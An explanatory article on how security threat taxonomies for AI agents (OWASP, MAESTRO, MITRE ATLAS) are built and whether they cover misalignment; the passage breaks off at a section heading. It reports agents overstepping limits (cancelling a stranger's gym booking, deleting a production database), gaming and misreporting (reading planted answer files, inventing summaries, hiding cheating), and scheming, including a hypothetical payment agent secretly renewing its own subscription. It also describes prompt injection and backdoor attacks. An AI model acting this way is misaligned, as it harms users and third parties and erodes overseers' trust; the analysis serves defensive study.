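# How security threat taxonomies for AI agents are built and whether they cover misalignment

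## AI agents, threat taxonomies and the three organisations

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses its own steps and acts through tools such as email, databases or a command line. As businesses gave agents real work, security organisations began to publish threat taxonomies for them. These are sets of named categories for what can go wrong, which security teams use to find and discuss risks. The three most prominent come from OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE. Computer security developed in response to attackers, and most of the categories describe something an attacker does. But an agent can also do damage when nobody has attacked it, which raises the question of whether these taxonomies cover that kind of damage.

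In mid-2026 Andrew, an employee of an Australian AI company, asked an OpenClaw agent running Anthropic's Claude model to book him into a popular morning gym class. Sharma (2026) describes the incident in *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot*, drawing on an ABC News report. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software that let it reserve classes months earlier than the rules allowed. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent tested the booking system, found it could cancel other people's reservations, and removed the person in first place, which left Andrew third. It then reported exactly what it had done. When Andrew told it to undo the change, it said it could not.

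The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, responded the day after the ABC story. ASD (2026) classed the case as goal misalignment and specification gaming. Specification gaming means that an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with the user's intention. That label is fair, but others also fit. Andrew did ask to move up the list, and the booking system did not check who was cancelling whose reservation. A security team could therefore describe the event, which involved no attacker, as an ambiguous instruction, a flaw in someone else's software, or misalignment, meaning that the model pursued an objective or used means that its operator did not intend.

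In a more damaging case, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, an American software company, according to the Australian Computer Society's article *Gone in 9 seconds*. The founder, Jeremy Crane, said the agent had no permission to do so.

Governments have started to count such events as security problems. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked industry for evidence on how to secure agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists attacks on models and deliberately planted backdoors. It also lists models that nobody has compromised but that still endanger confidentiality, availability or integrity, for instance because they pursue misaligned objectives. Computer security traditionally protects these three properties, which mean that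 secrets stay secret, services stay up and records stay correct. The gym's waiting list is a security matter by that test, since the agent left an incorrect record.

### What an agent consists of

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software, which engineers call scaffolding, connects the model to its tools. The scaffolding sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a calendar search for Thursday. The scaffolding runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which picks the next step. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or some limit stops it.

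Most agents have more parts than that. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to agent threats, treats memory as a typical feature alongside planning and tool use. Memory can last for one session or persist across many, so a document an agent read in March may affect what it does in June. An agent also needs permissions, meaning the accounts and access rights it works under. Some agents create other agents and give them parts of the job. Autonomy varies widely. In some products the programmer fixes the sequence of steps in code, while in others the model's reasoning alone determines the next step.

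A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if a person acts on it, but an agent can take the wrong action itself. In ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain warn that every tool, data source and memory store an agent uses also widens the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can get in. In their example, a procurement agent has broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits that access, and uses it to modify contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because every action was taken through a trusted account.

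Permissions matter just as much when there is no attacker. The agencies describe an agent that installs software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow that. The agencies also describe an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates to avoid reboots even though nobody told it to. The records of both cases would look much the same, with an agent using rights that its owner had given it.

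### Vulnerabilities and prompt injection

Security specialists distinguish between four words that are often used interchangeably in everyday speech. For example, an online shop's search program might paste whatever a visitor types into a database command written in the query language SQL. That flaw is a *vulnerability*. The *threat* is that somebody types a fragment of SQL instead of a product name, and the database runs it and returns the customer records. The *risk* combines the likelihood of that happening with the harm it would do, so it is greater for a shop that stores thousands of home addresses than for one that stores only a public price list. A *mitigation* is anything that reduces the risk, such as a parameterised query, which passes the visitor's text to the database separately from the command so that the database can never run it.

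Usage is less consistent than this in practice. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* defines a threat as an action that can cause harm, but adds that some parts of the profession use the word for the person behind the action. Under the second definition, an AI agent that nobody attacked poses no threat, however much damage it does.

The attack on the shop is SQL injection, which developers now know how to prevent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites. David C wrote the article because security professionals kept assuming that the same defence would work on language models.

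Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it so that the model follows it as an instruction. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that gives a model a CV and tells it to score whether the CV meets the requirements. A candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system, as long as the system reads the file. ASD and its partners point out that a phishing email could similarly induce an inbox-monitoring agent to download malware.

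The attack is possible because a language model receives one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's hidden line arrive in the same sequence, with no reliable boundary between them. A database engine treats commands and stored values differently, so an engineer can enforce the boundary there. Developers can train a language model to prioritise the instruction, or wrap the CV in tags that mark it as data. These measures make an attack harder but not impossible, and David C thinks it quite likely that nothing will ever fully prevent it.

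*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares prompt injection to a flaw in old telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. A new standard in the 1980s fixed this by sending the commands down a separate channel. Language models still had no equivalent in June 2026, when *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported on a conference talk by Ariel Fogel, a security researcher and OWASP contributor. Fogel argued that agents have made the flaw more serious, since a successful injection can now set off a chain of real actions instead of just producing a bad answer. Some familiar defences had even backfired, such as allow-lists, which name the commands an agent may run. They had made certain attacks easier because the commands the attackers needed were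 already on the list.

Practitioners therefore concentrate on limiting the damage. The developer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Fogel considered this a useful rule of thumb but pointed to research in which attacks worked with only two of the three properties. David C recommends another rule, which came from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this rule, an agent could not pay invoices while reading email from strangers.

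### Threat modelling and STRIDE

Threat modelling means listing what could go wrong in a particular system and deciding what to do about each item. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, included it among the main recommendations when it released the six agencies' guidance in May. Most modern versions follow four questions that Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. The team asks what it is building or changing, how that could fail, how it will respond, and whether it did the work well. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) gives the exact wording and the reasons for not changing it.

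Suppose a company wants to give its staff a booking agent like Andrew's. To answer "What are we working on?", the team sketches the system, often as a diagram of how data flows between the model, the staff calendar, the email account and the outside booking sites. To answer "What can go wrong?", one person suggests an email with hidden instructions. Another suggests a less obvious threat, that the agent might cancel a stranger's reservation to please its user.

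A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" by mitigating a risk, eliminating it by dropping the feature, accepting it, or transferring it, for example to an insurer. "Did we do a good job?" began as a fairly mechanical check that a diagram and a list of threats existed. Shostack now also asks it about organisations over longer periods, to see whether they have fewer incidents and less rework. The practitioners behind the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles for the field, prefer "a good enough job", and OWASP uses their wording.

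Taxonomies help a team answer the question "What can go wrong?", because a team working from memory will miss things. Shostack worded the question broadly, partly to avoid arguments over what counts as a threat, and an answer need not involve an attacker. OWASP, however, describes threat modelling as analysing a system "from an adversarial perspective". A team that starts from that description and a list of attacks could easily miss the stranger's reservation.

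The classic aid is STRIDE, from a 1999 Microsoft paper by Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg. It sorts threats into spoofing (posing as somebody else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, called STRIDE a good starting point but too narrow for agents, because it has no categories for attacks on machine learning, such as corrupting a model's training data, and works poorly for systems that make their own decisions or interact with one another. Huang also listed goal misalignment among the gaps in older methods, but the example given, a "corrupted" trading agent that maximises losses, sounds closer to sabotage than to the example of Andrew's gym.

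### OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that relies heavily on volunteers and publishes its material for free. Developers know it best for its Top 10 list of web application risks. Its Agentic Security Initiative publishes a Top 10 for agentic applications and a list of agent threats with mitigations for each. The threat list is for people who build and defend agents, mostly developers, software architects and security staff.

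The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit membership body that became known for its cloud computing guidance and certification and has since moved into AI. Its framework for agents, MAESTRO, stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome. It appeared on the Alliance's blog in February 2025 with Ken Huang as the only named author. Huang runs the company DistributedApps.ai and co-chairs the Alliance's AI safety working groups.

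MITRE is a non-profit corporation that operates research centres for the US government. Security teams around the world use its ATT&CK catalogue, which describes how intruders behave on ordinary computer networks. ATLAS is the companion catalogue for AI. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy that regularly reviews new technology, described ATLAS as more focused than ATT&CK and as covering agentic systems, machine learning pipelines and language model applications. It valued ATLAS for giving teams a shared vocabulary. In its experience, teams without one overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise.

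| Framework | How it organises the subject | What a team finds in it |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's lists | By risk | Named threats, such as memory poisoning, with mitigations |
| MAESTRO | By layer of the system | Seven layers, such as data operations, with the threats to each |
| ATLAS | By what adversaries do | Techniques, meaning ways to achieve a step of an attack |

How a framework is organised affects how easily it can cover a failure that has no attacker. Each ATLAS entry describes an adversary's action, and the gym case had no adversary. A list of risks or a set of layers does not require one, so whether Andrew's agent fits depends on how each entry is worded.

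The frameworks also overlap. OWASP refers readers to ATLAS and other sources for threats that are not specific to agents. It describes MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE but did not adopt it for its own threat list, partly because formal methods can deter newcomers and partly because MAESTRO also covers traditional machine learning and application threats, which OWASP wanted to leave to its other guides.

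## Attacks, accidents and misalignment

Suppose a building firm uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, checks them against the firm's orders and supplier records, and sends payments through the bank. Then $48,000 that the firm owes a timber merchant goes to someone else's account. The firm loses the same amount whether the cause is an attack, an accident or misalignment, but the cause affects what the firm should do next and whether its security team could have seen the problem coming.

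### Security and safety

Security deals with harm caused by someone crossing a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party into a more trusted part of a system. The firm's mailbox is one because anyone can email it. Safety deals with harm caused by the system's own operation. If a fraudster's email steers the agent into paying the fraudster, that is a security failure. If the agent misreads a 1 as a 7 on a scanned invoice, that is a safety failure, because nobody has crossed a boundary.

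*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), a critique of current AI safety practice, separates safety from security in much the same way. An organisation enforces security at boundaries set by its own policy, often around a single component, whereas safety is a property of the whole system, including its users. Safety work can also stop once the remaining risk is one that society tolerates, while security work has to continue because attackers adapt.

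Accidents and attacks also call for different tools. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number that Bob can recalculate from the message. But an eavesdropper who alters the message can work out a new checksum to match, so Alice also needs cryptography with a secret key. The building firm has a similar problem. Many bank account numbers contain check digits that catch typing errors, but they don't catch a fraudster's account number, because it is valid.

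Lin and colleagues distinguish the terms by intent, using AI safety for unintended harm, including harm from misaligned objectives, and AI security for deliberate attacks. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, instead uses safety as the umbrella term for preventing unacceptable outcomes, "whether accidental or adversarial", and keeps security for protection against adversaries. Under that definition, the fraudster's email causes a safety failure as well. Official usage also varies. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, but the institute still studies models that misbehave without being attacked.

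Agents complicate all these definitions, because an agent can itself cross a boundary. The gym case was a safety problem for Andrew, whose agent had used unintended means. It was also a security problem for the gym, because an outsider had altered its records, and it made little difference to the gym that the outsider was a program.

### What counts as misalignment

Misalignment is a kind of safety failure in which a model pursues an objective, or uses means, that its developer or operator did not intend and that no attacker supplied. Many things that could go wrong at the building firm are not misalignment. A hallucination is false content that a model presents as fact, such as an account number that appears in no invoice or record. Misreading a 1 as a 7 is a simple error. In both cases the agent is still pursuing the right objective, paying the timber merchant. Ambiguous instructions leave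 room for a choice that the person giving them did not foresee. In a compromise, an attacker takes control of the agent, or of something it relies on, and replaces the owner's objective with their own.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by where the reason for the harm lies. The paper calls a model misaligned when the model "knowingly" causes harm that its developer did not intend, but it defines "knowingly" broadly. The word covers any harm whose reason is intrinsic, meaning that it lies inside the model or its training, even if the model could not put the reason into words. If the reason is extrinsic, meaning that it lies in the outside world, the harm is a mistake. In the paper's example, an AI makes a mistake when it jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, because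 nobody told it where the user was.

By this test, the payment agent makes a mistake if it pays an account that the merchant closed yesterday without telling anyone. It is misaligned if training has taught it to prefer any payment that goes through over one it would have to query. The test is useful because it doesn't require settling whether a model knows things the way a person does. It also makes misalignment a very broad category that includes biased loan decisions and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

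The output alone may not reveal which kind of failure occurred. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave models a batch of office tasks in which one task file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older Anthropic model, found that the article it had to summarise was missing. It read the scoring code, noted that the code checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary. Anyone who saw only the summary would have taken it for a hallucination.

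### Reward hacking, specification gaming and scheming

The invented summary is an example of specification gaming, the same kind of shortcut that ASD saw in the gym case. Reward hacking is the corresponding behaviour in training, where a model learns to earn its reward in a way that its trainers did not intend, such as cheating on an assessment (Fortune, 2026). Many researchers use the two terms interchangeably.

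The behaviour comes largely from reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, including shortcuts. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back one training run after its agents had learned to satisfy a reward for honesty by piling on disclaimers.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested the link by comparing four pairs of models, before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, by between 32% and 170%. One of their settings is close to the building firm's. On the last day of the quarter, a sales agent has too few valid sales in its inbox to reach its quota, but it can reach it by logging a sale that belongs to someone else. Gaming rose by an average of 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. The gap may exist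 because so much of the training used coding problems. If so, office agents could game their tasks more often as developers train them on more office work.

Newer models still cheat. Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, gave nine current agents hard assignments and planted opportunities to cheat, such as a file containing the answer. They counted an agent as cheating if it deliberately read the file, but not if it merely came across it. Across ten kinds of task, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating score, 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, 77.9%. In one run, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess the model's abilities. After seven rejected designs, it found a file with a colleague's submission, noted that it should not look at the file, and opened it with its next command.

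These figures depend heavily on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found no exploits in two Claude models and an exploit rate of 13.9% in the worst model. Scaffolding also made a large difference in *CheatBench*, where Muse Spark 1.3 had an average cheating rate of 41.6% with its provider's scaffolding and 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative.

The wording of the task also affected how often agents cheated. An earlier chess test had asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence to ask agents to demonstrate their ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. Some of the apparent cheating in the original test may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of an unclear request.

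That explanation is harder to apply to the coding agents in *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026). Gui removed the answers from the test environment, but on the hardest problems nearly every model still searched for them, first in the project's version history and eventually across the whole file system. Gui considers this a shortcut the models learned in training environments where the answers did leak.

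Scheming is the covert, strategic pursuit of a misaligned goal. It differs from gaming a metric, which a model may do openly. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) ran five agents through 400 simulated workplace scenarios. The agents schemed most when their instructions included a long-term goal, such as self-preservation, alongside the immediate task. Some scheming occurred even without such a goal or any hints. The study cannot show how common scheming is in ordinary use, because it kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already schemed.

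*AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a less direct approach. During routine work, its agents learned from emails and records that they were under threat and had an improper way to respond. In one scenario, an agent that reviews insurance claims has to process the expenses of an employee who wants it shut down, and it can delay payment by flagging the claims as suspicious. Across all scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.2%. When the researchers removed both the threat and the opportunity, no model misbehaved in more than 1.3% of runs. The building firm's agent may therefore behave impeccably for months, then misbehave after an email reveals a threat and a way to respond to it.

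### Five causes of one wrong payment

The firm's $48,000 could have gone astray in at least five ways.

In the first, a fraudster emails an invoice in the timber merchant's name. The fraudster adds white text on a white background, saying that the merchant has changed banks and that the agent should update the supplier record before paying. This is a prompt injection that achieves goal hijacking, in which an outside party replaces or alters an agent's objective. If the invoice had listed a false account number in plain view, it would have been ordinary invoice fraud, which also works on human clerks.

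The agent can make a wrong payment even without a fraudster. Suppose the firm buys timber from Harlow Timber and hires vans from Harlow Transport. The finance manager types "pay Harlow what we owe", and the agent pays the van company, which fits the instruction but isn't what the manager meant.

A third possibility is a badly chosen performance target. The firm judges the agent by the number of bills it closes, and the merchant's bank details fail a routine check. The agent should leave the bill open and ask, but instead it finds an old account in the archive that the bank's system still accepts. It pays the money into that account, which now belongs to the merchant's former owner, and marks the bill as closed.

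The agent may instead have a concealed objective. It reads in the mailbox that the firm will not renew the subscription that keeps the agent running, so it pays the software company for another year and records the payment as a timber purchase. This is scheming because the agent falsified the entry. If it had renewed the subscription openly, believing the firm had forgotten, it would have overstepped its authority without hiding anything.

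Finally, an attacker may have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. In this case, the attacker added fake accounting records to the model's training data months before the firm bought the agent. In those records, any invoice whose reference number ended in a certain string passed the account check. The attacker now sends an invoice with that string and a new account number, and the agent records the check as passed and pays.

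| Cause | Who supplied the objective | What the logs would show | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected invoice | The fraudster, through the invoice | Hidden text, then a change to the supplier record | The firm, by stopping emails from triggering changes to bank details |
| Ambiguous instruction | The finance manager | Two matching suppliers and no question to the manager | The manager, or whoever can set the agent to ask |
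| Gamed metric | The firm, which chose the target; training may have added the habit of chasing it | A failed check, a search for another account, a closed bill | The firm, by changing the target; the model's developer, by changing the training |
| Concealed objective | Nobody on purpose; it emerged from training | A payment whose recipient does not match its label | The developer; the firm can only limit the damage |
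| Backdoor | The attacker, during training | An ordinary-looking invoice and a check wrongly marked as passed | The developer; the firm can switch to another model |

Real logs would be harder to read than the table suggests. Many models write out some of their reasoning before they act, and an investigator would look there for the motive. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The models often did not mention it in their written reasoning (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026). When the institute asked them afterwards whether they had cheated, they said in less than half of cases that what they had done was wrong, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

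Zhang and colleagues had a related difficulty. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in more than half of their runs, but its reasoning showed a full grasp of the situation in only 30% of its responses. They interpret misbehaviour as a failure of values when the reasoning shows full understanding. When it shows only partial understanding, the model may have lacked the ability to see what was wrong, or its written reasoning may not have reflected how it reached its decision. At the building firm, an investigator could easily mistake a gamed metric for a clumsy error, or the reverse.

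The fixes are uncertain too. The firm could tell its agent not to cheat, but when Phan and colleagues added such reminders to their prompts, cheating decreased but did not stop, and one model's score rose under one of the two wordings. Developers can also fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour, and Anthropic has renewed its efforts to do so. But it admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal the severe misalignment behind several incidents in 2026.

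### When the attacker is in the training data

The backdoor is an attack by the definition used here, because someone deliberately supplied the objective. Lin and colleagues would agree, since they classify training-data poisoning as a security problem. But Shah and colleagues count flawed training data among the intrinsic causes of misalignment, so on their account the attacker has produced a misaligned model. They also warn that their risk areas overlap.

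The model could have learned the same rule even if nobody had planted anything. Its training data might have happened to include thousands of genuine invoices from a large supplier whose reference numbers all ended in the same string and whose accounts were always correct, and the model could have learned from them that such invoices need no checking. This resembles what Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns something that fits its training data but goes wrong in new situations. The two models might behave identically on that Friday, and the only difference between the attack and the accident would be in the history of a dataset that the building firm has never seen.

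A security team that searches the logs for an outside instruction would find none in either case. Either way, the firm can stop the payments, restrict the agent's permissions and complain to the developer. The origin matters more to the developer, who needs to know whether to look for an intruder or for a flaw in how it collects data.

### Four questions about coverage

A taxonomy can mention misalignment without being much use to the building firm. Four questions help to show how far a category covers it:

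1. Does the category name misaligned behaviour?
2. Does its definition still hold when nobody attacks?
3. Does an experiment or incident without an attacker stand behind it?
4. Would the listed defences work when the agent itself is the source of the harm, and can the framework's reader carry them out?

These four questions are this reference's own test, and OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE have not adopted them. A category that fails all four can still be valuable to a security team.

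A taxonomy might define a category called "payment diversion" as an attacker causing an agent to pay the wrong account. This covers the injected invoice and the backdoor but fails the second question, because the other three causes involve no attacker. Rewording the definition as "an agent pays the wrong account" would solve that, but a team might still think only of typing errors, so it helps to name misalignment. If every example behind the category is a prompt injection, the new wording is a guess about what agents do by themselves. The experiments with planted answer files would count as evidence for the third question, while a demonstration of hidden text in an invoice would not.

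The fourth question has two halves because a defence may not work against a given cause, or the firm may be unable to use it. Software that strips hidden text out of invoices would stop the injected invoice but none of the other four causes. Retraining the model might remove a concealed objective, but the building firm has no means of doing it. The firm could immediately have a clerk phone the supplier to confirm the account before any large payment, which would probably catch the problem whichever of the five causes produced it.

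A security organisation could fairly argue that accidents and misalignment are not its job, because security teams know how to think about attackers and do not train models. Lin and colleagues warn that if the boundary between safety and security is unclear, research may lose focus and policy may not match the risk. A taxonomy that tried to list every way an agent can fail might also become too long for anyone to use.

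This answer is inadequate because several publishers have claimed to cover more than attacks. In the press release for its Top 10 for agents, OWASP (2025) says its generative AI project documents "security and safety risks", and it has argued elsewhere that the two can no longer be separated. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, present the list's last entry, Rogue Agents, as a response to agents that had begun to show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) treats the British cheating results as a matter for security and risk teams, although no attacker was involved. A firm that believes these statements may conclude that it has dealt with misalignment, so it is reasonable to check whether the categories support them.

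The objection is stronger for ATLAS, whose stated subject is adversaries. A team that relies on ATLAS may need another source that covers agents gaming a metric or concealing an objective.

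## OWASP's threat list and Top 10 for agents

OWASP has published two main documents on what can go wrong with AI agents. *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* first appeared in February 2025, and version 1.1, from December 2025, describes 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17. The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* also came out in December 2025, and OWASP (2025) presents it as a clear starting point for reducing the most critical risks. Its entries are numbered ASI01 to ASI10, where ASI stands for Agentic Security Initiative.

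A team can use the threat list to examine a particular system piece by piece, and the Top 10 to decide what to look at first. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the initiative's co-lead, calls the Top 10 a compass for the top risks, built on the group's existing work. OWASP updated the threat list to match the Top 10, but the two don't correspond one to one. T4 (overloading an agent until it slows down or fails), T7 (Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors) and T8 (actions that nobody can trace) have no entries of their own in the Top 10. The closest entry to misalignment there is ASI10, Rogue Agents.

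### How the threat list works

OWASP begins with a reference architecture, a generic diagram of an agent's parts that a team can compare with its own system. The single-agent version shows the model, tools and memory. The multi-agent version adds messages between agents and sometimes a coordinating agent that assigns work.

The team then answers six questions about its agent. Each "yes" leads to a group of threats, and the six groups together contain all 17.

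| Question | Threats to consider if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does the agent work out its own steps? | Goal manipulation (T6), misaligned and deceptive behaviours (T7), untraceable actions (T8) |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | Memory poisoning (T1), cascading hallucinations (T5) |
| Does it act through tools or other systems? | Tool misuse (T2), privilege compromise (T3), resource overload (T4), code attacks (T11), abuse of agent protocols (T16), supply chain compromise (T17) |
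| Does it rely on authentication? | Identity spoofing (T9) |
| Does it need people in order to work? | Overwhelmed human reviewers (T10), manipulation of users (T15) |
| Does it rely on several agents? | Poisoned messages between agents (T12), rogue agents (T13), human attacks on groups of agents (T14) |

The building firm's payment agent chooses its own steps, so the first question would lead the firm to consider T6, such as an invoice with hidden instructions. The second would lead it to consider memory poisoning. In OWASP's example, someone keeps submitting slightly altered fraudulent expense claims to an agent that learns from what it processes. The agent flags the claims at first but later approves them as normal.

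The fifth question leads to a scenario very close to the firm's missing $48,000. In it, an attacker hides instructions in content that an office assistant reads, and the assistant replaces a supplier's bank details with the attacker's. An employee who trusts the assistant then makes the transfer. The sixth question doesn't apply because the firm has only one agent, so the firm would skip the last group, including the entry on rogue agents.

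For each threat, OWASP gives a description, several scenarios and a list of mitigations. It also applies the list to three systems: an office copilot with access to a user's email and files, a set of home security cameras, and an agent that processes expense claims. These worked examples are often more informative than the descriptions because they show what OWASP meant.

### The ten risks

The Top 10 has no decision path. Sotiropoulos and colleagues introduced it as a response to incidents, and they named an incident for six of the ten entries.

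| Entry | In plain words | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak: a hidden prompt in an email made Microsoft's Copilot leak data |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q: a coding assistant shipped with a planted instruction to wipe users' systems |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with access rights it should not have | None |
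| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, model or other outside component is malicious or altered | GitHub MCP exploit: planted content led an agent to misuse its access to GitHub, a site for storing code |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs harmful code | AutoGPT: a web page got an agent to run an attacker's script |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in the agent's memory changes what it does later | Gemini memory attack: planted text altered what Google's assistant remembered |
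| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone fakes, alters or replays messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve something harmful because they trust the agent | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent acts harmfully outside its intended purpose | Replit: a coding agent deleted a production database |

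The slides by Sotiropoulos illustrate the other four. For ASI03, they describe a coding assistant whose powerful GitHub access token leaks to a less trusted agent. An attacker then gets that agent to use the token to make a private code repository public. In the ASI08 example, a security agent mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack, and other agents act on its alert by shutting down parts of the network.

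Sotiropoulos and colleagues call the ten risks "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters". This description is too strong for some of the risks. The AutoGPT attack was a demonstration by Positive Security, a security research firm, and the planted instruction in Amazon Q did not execute as its author intended. Both cases show that an attack is possible, which is a good reason to defend against it, but they don't show that companies were losing data or money that way.

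The two documents also classify some incidents differently. OWASP's threat list puts both Amazon Q and Replit under supply chain compromise (T17). That category fits Amazon Q, where an attacker tampered with the software before it reached users, better than it fits Replit, where nobody had tampered with anything.

Some entries in the Top 10 are broader than their counterparts in the threat list. T2, Tool Misuse, begins with attackers who manipulate an agent, but ASI02 doesn't require an attacker. In the definition quoted by Chris Hughes, a security author who reviewed the Top 10, the agent stays within its authorised privileges but uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way, for instance by deleting valuable data. A hallucination can also start a cascading failure under ASI08, and ASI09 covers "misaligned designs" as well as adversaries.

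The cancellation of a stranger's gym reservation by Andrew's agent could therefore be classified under ASI02. This would help a security team that wanted to restrict the cancellation tool, but the team still would not know whether the agent had misunderstood the request or had learned to get results by any available means. If it had learned to do that, the problem could reappear with a different tool.

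### How OWASP made the lists

Volunteers wrote both documents. OWASP credits 39 contributors and seven reviewers for the threat list. Many of them work for software companies such as SAP and Intuit, or for security vendors such as Zenity and Palo Alto Networks. Commercial sponsors help fund the project, but OWASP gives them no special say in its governance.

The threat list also draws on earlier taxonomies from NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, academic researchers and companies, including one by the security firm Precize. Ken Huang, who wrote MAESTRO, was a core contributor to the list, so if both include the same category, that isn't quite the same as two separate groups identifying it.

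The Top 10 was a larger project. In its press release, OWASP (2025) describes more than a year of research and revision, with input from over 100 people. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments, and may be counting people who responded to the public draft. Sotiropoulos says those consulted included NIST, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and financial regulator, and companies such as Airbus and JPMorgan. Some entries changed names, so the press release refers to Agent Behavior Hijacking where the list has Agent Goal Hijack.

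An 11-person expert review board provided further oversight. It included Apostol Vassilev, who leads NIST's work on attacks against AI; two researchers from the Alan Turing Institute; and two members of the Microsoft team that tests the company's AI by attacking it. Others came from Cisco, Oracle, Amazon's cloud business and Zenity.

This process is well suited to finding attacks that the authors missed and advice that engineers could not follow, but it is less obviously suited to misalignment. Most of the board members whose specialty the slides mention work in security, and none has a job title that refers to alignment. This may help explain why so many entries start with an attacker, even where the same harm could happen without one.

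### Models as components and as actors

OWASP also has an older Top 10 for applications built on language models, which covers chatbots and similar products as well as agents. In August 2026 it released a new edition, which draws on expert opinion and incident data to rank risks. According to OWASP (2026), this edition maps its risks to the Top 10 for agents, MITRE ATLAS and other frameworks.

The new edition separates the two lists more clearly. Cyber Security News reports that it distinguishes a model used as a component from a model that is an actor, which has tools, persistent memory and the right to execute actions. Teams whose model is an actor should use the Top 10 for agents alongside the general list.

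The recruitment system David C describes is a component if it only reads a CV and returns a score to a recruiter. If the company also lets the model reject candidates by email, book interviews and remember earlier applicants, the system becomes an actor, and the company needs both lists. A hidden line in a CV can still corrupt the score, and it can now also make the system send emails or change what it remembers about other people.

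The boundary depends on what the model can do, not on whether anyone is attacking it, so it is also useful for thinking about misalignment. If a scoring model has learned a bad shortcut, a recruiter might notice the bad scores. A model that can send emails could use the same shortcut to reject a hundred applicants before anyone looks.

### The two definitions of T7

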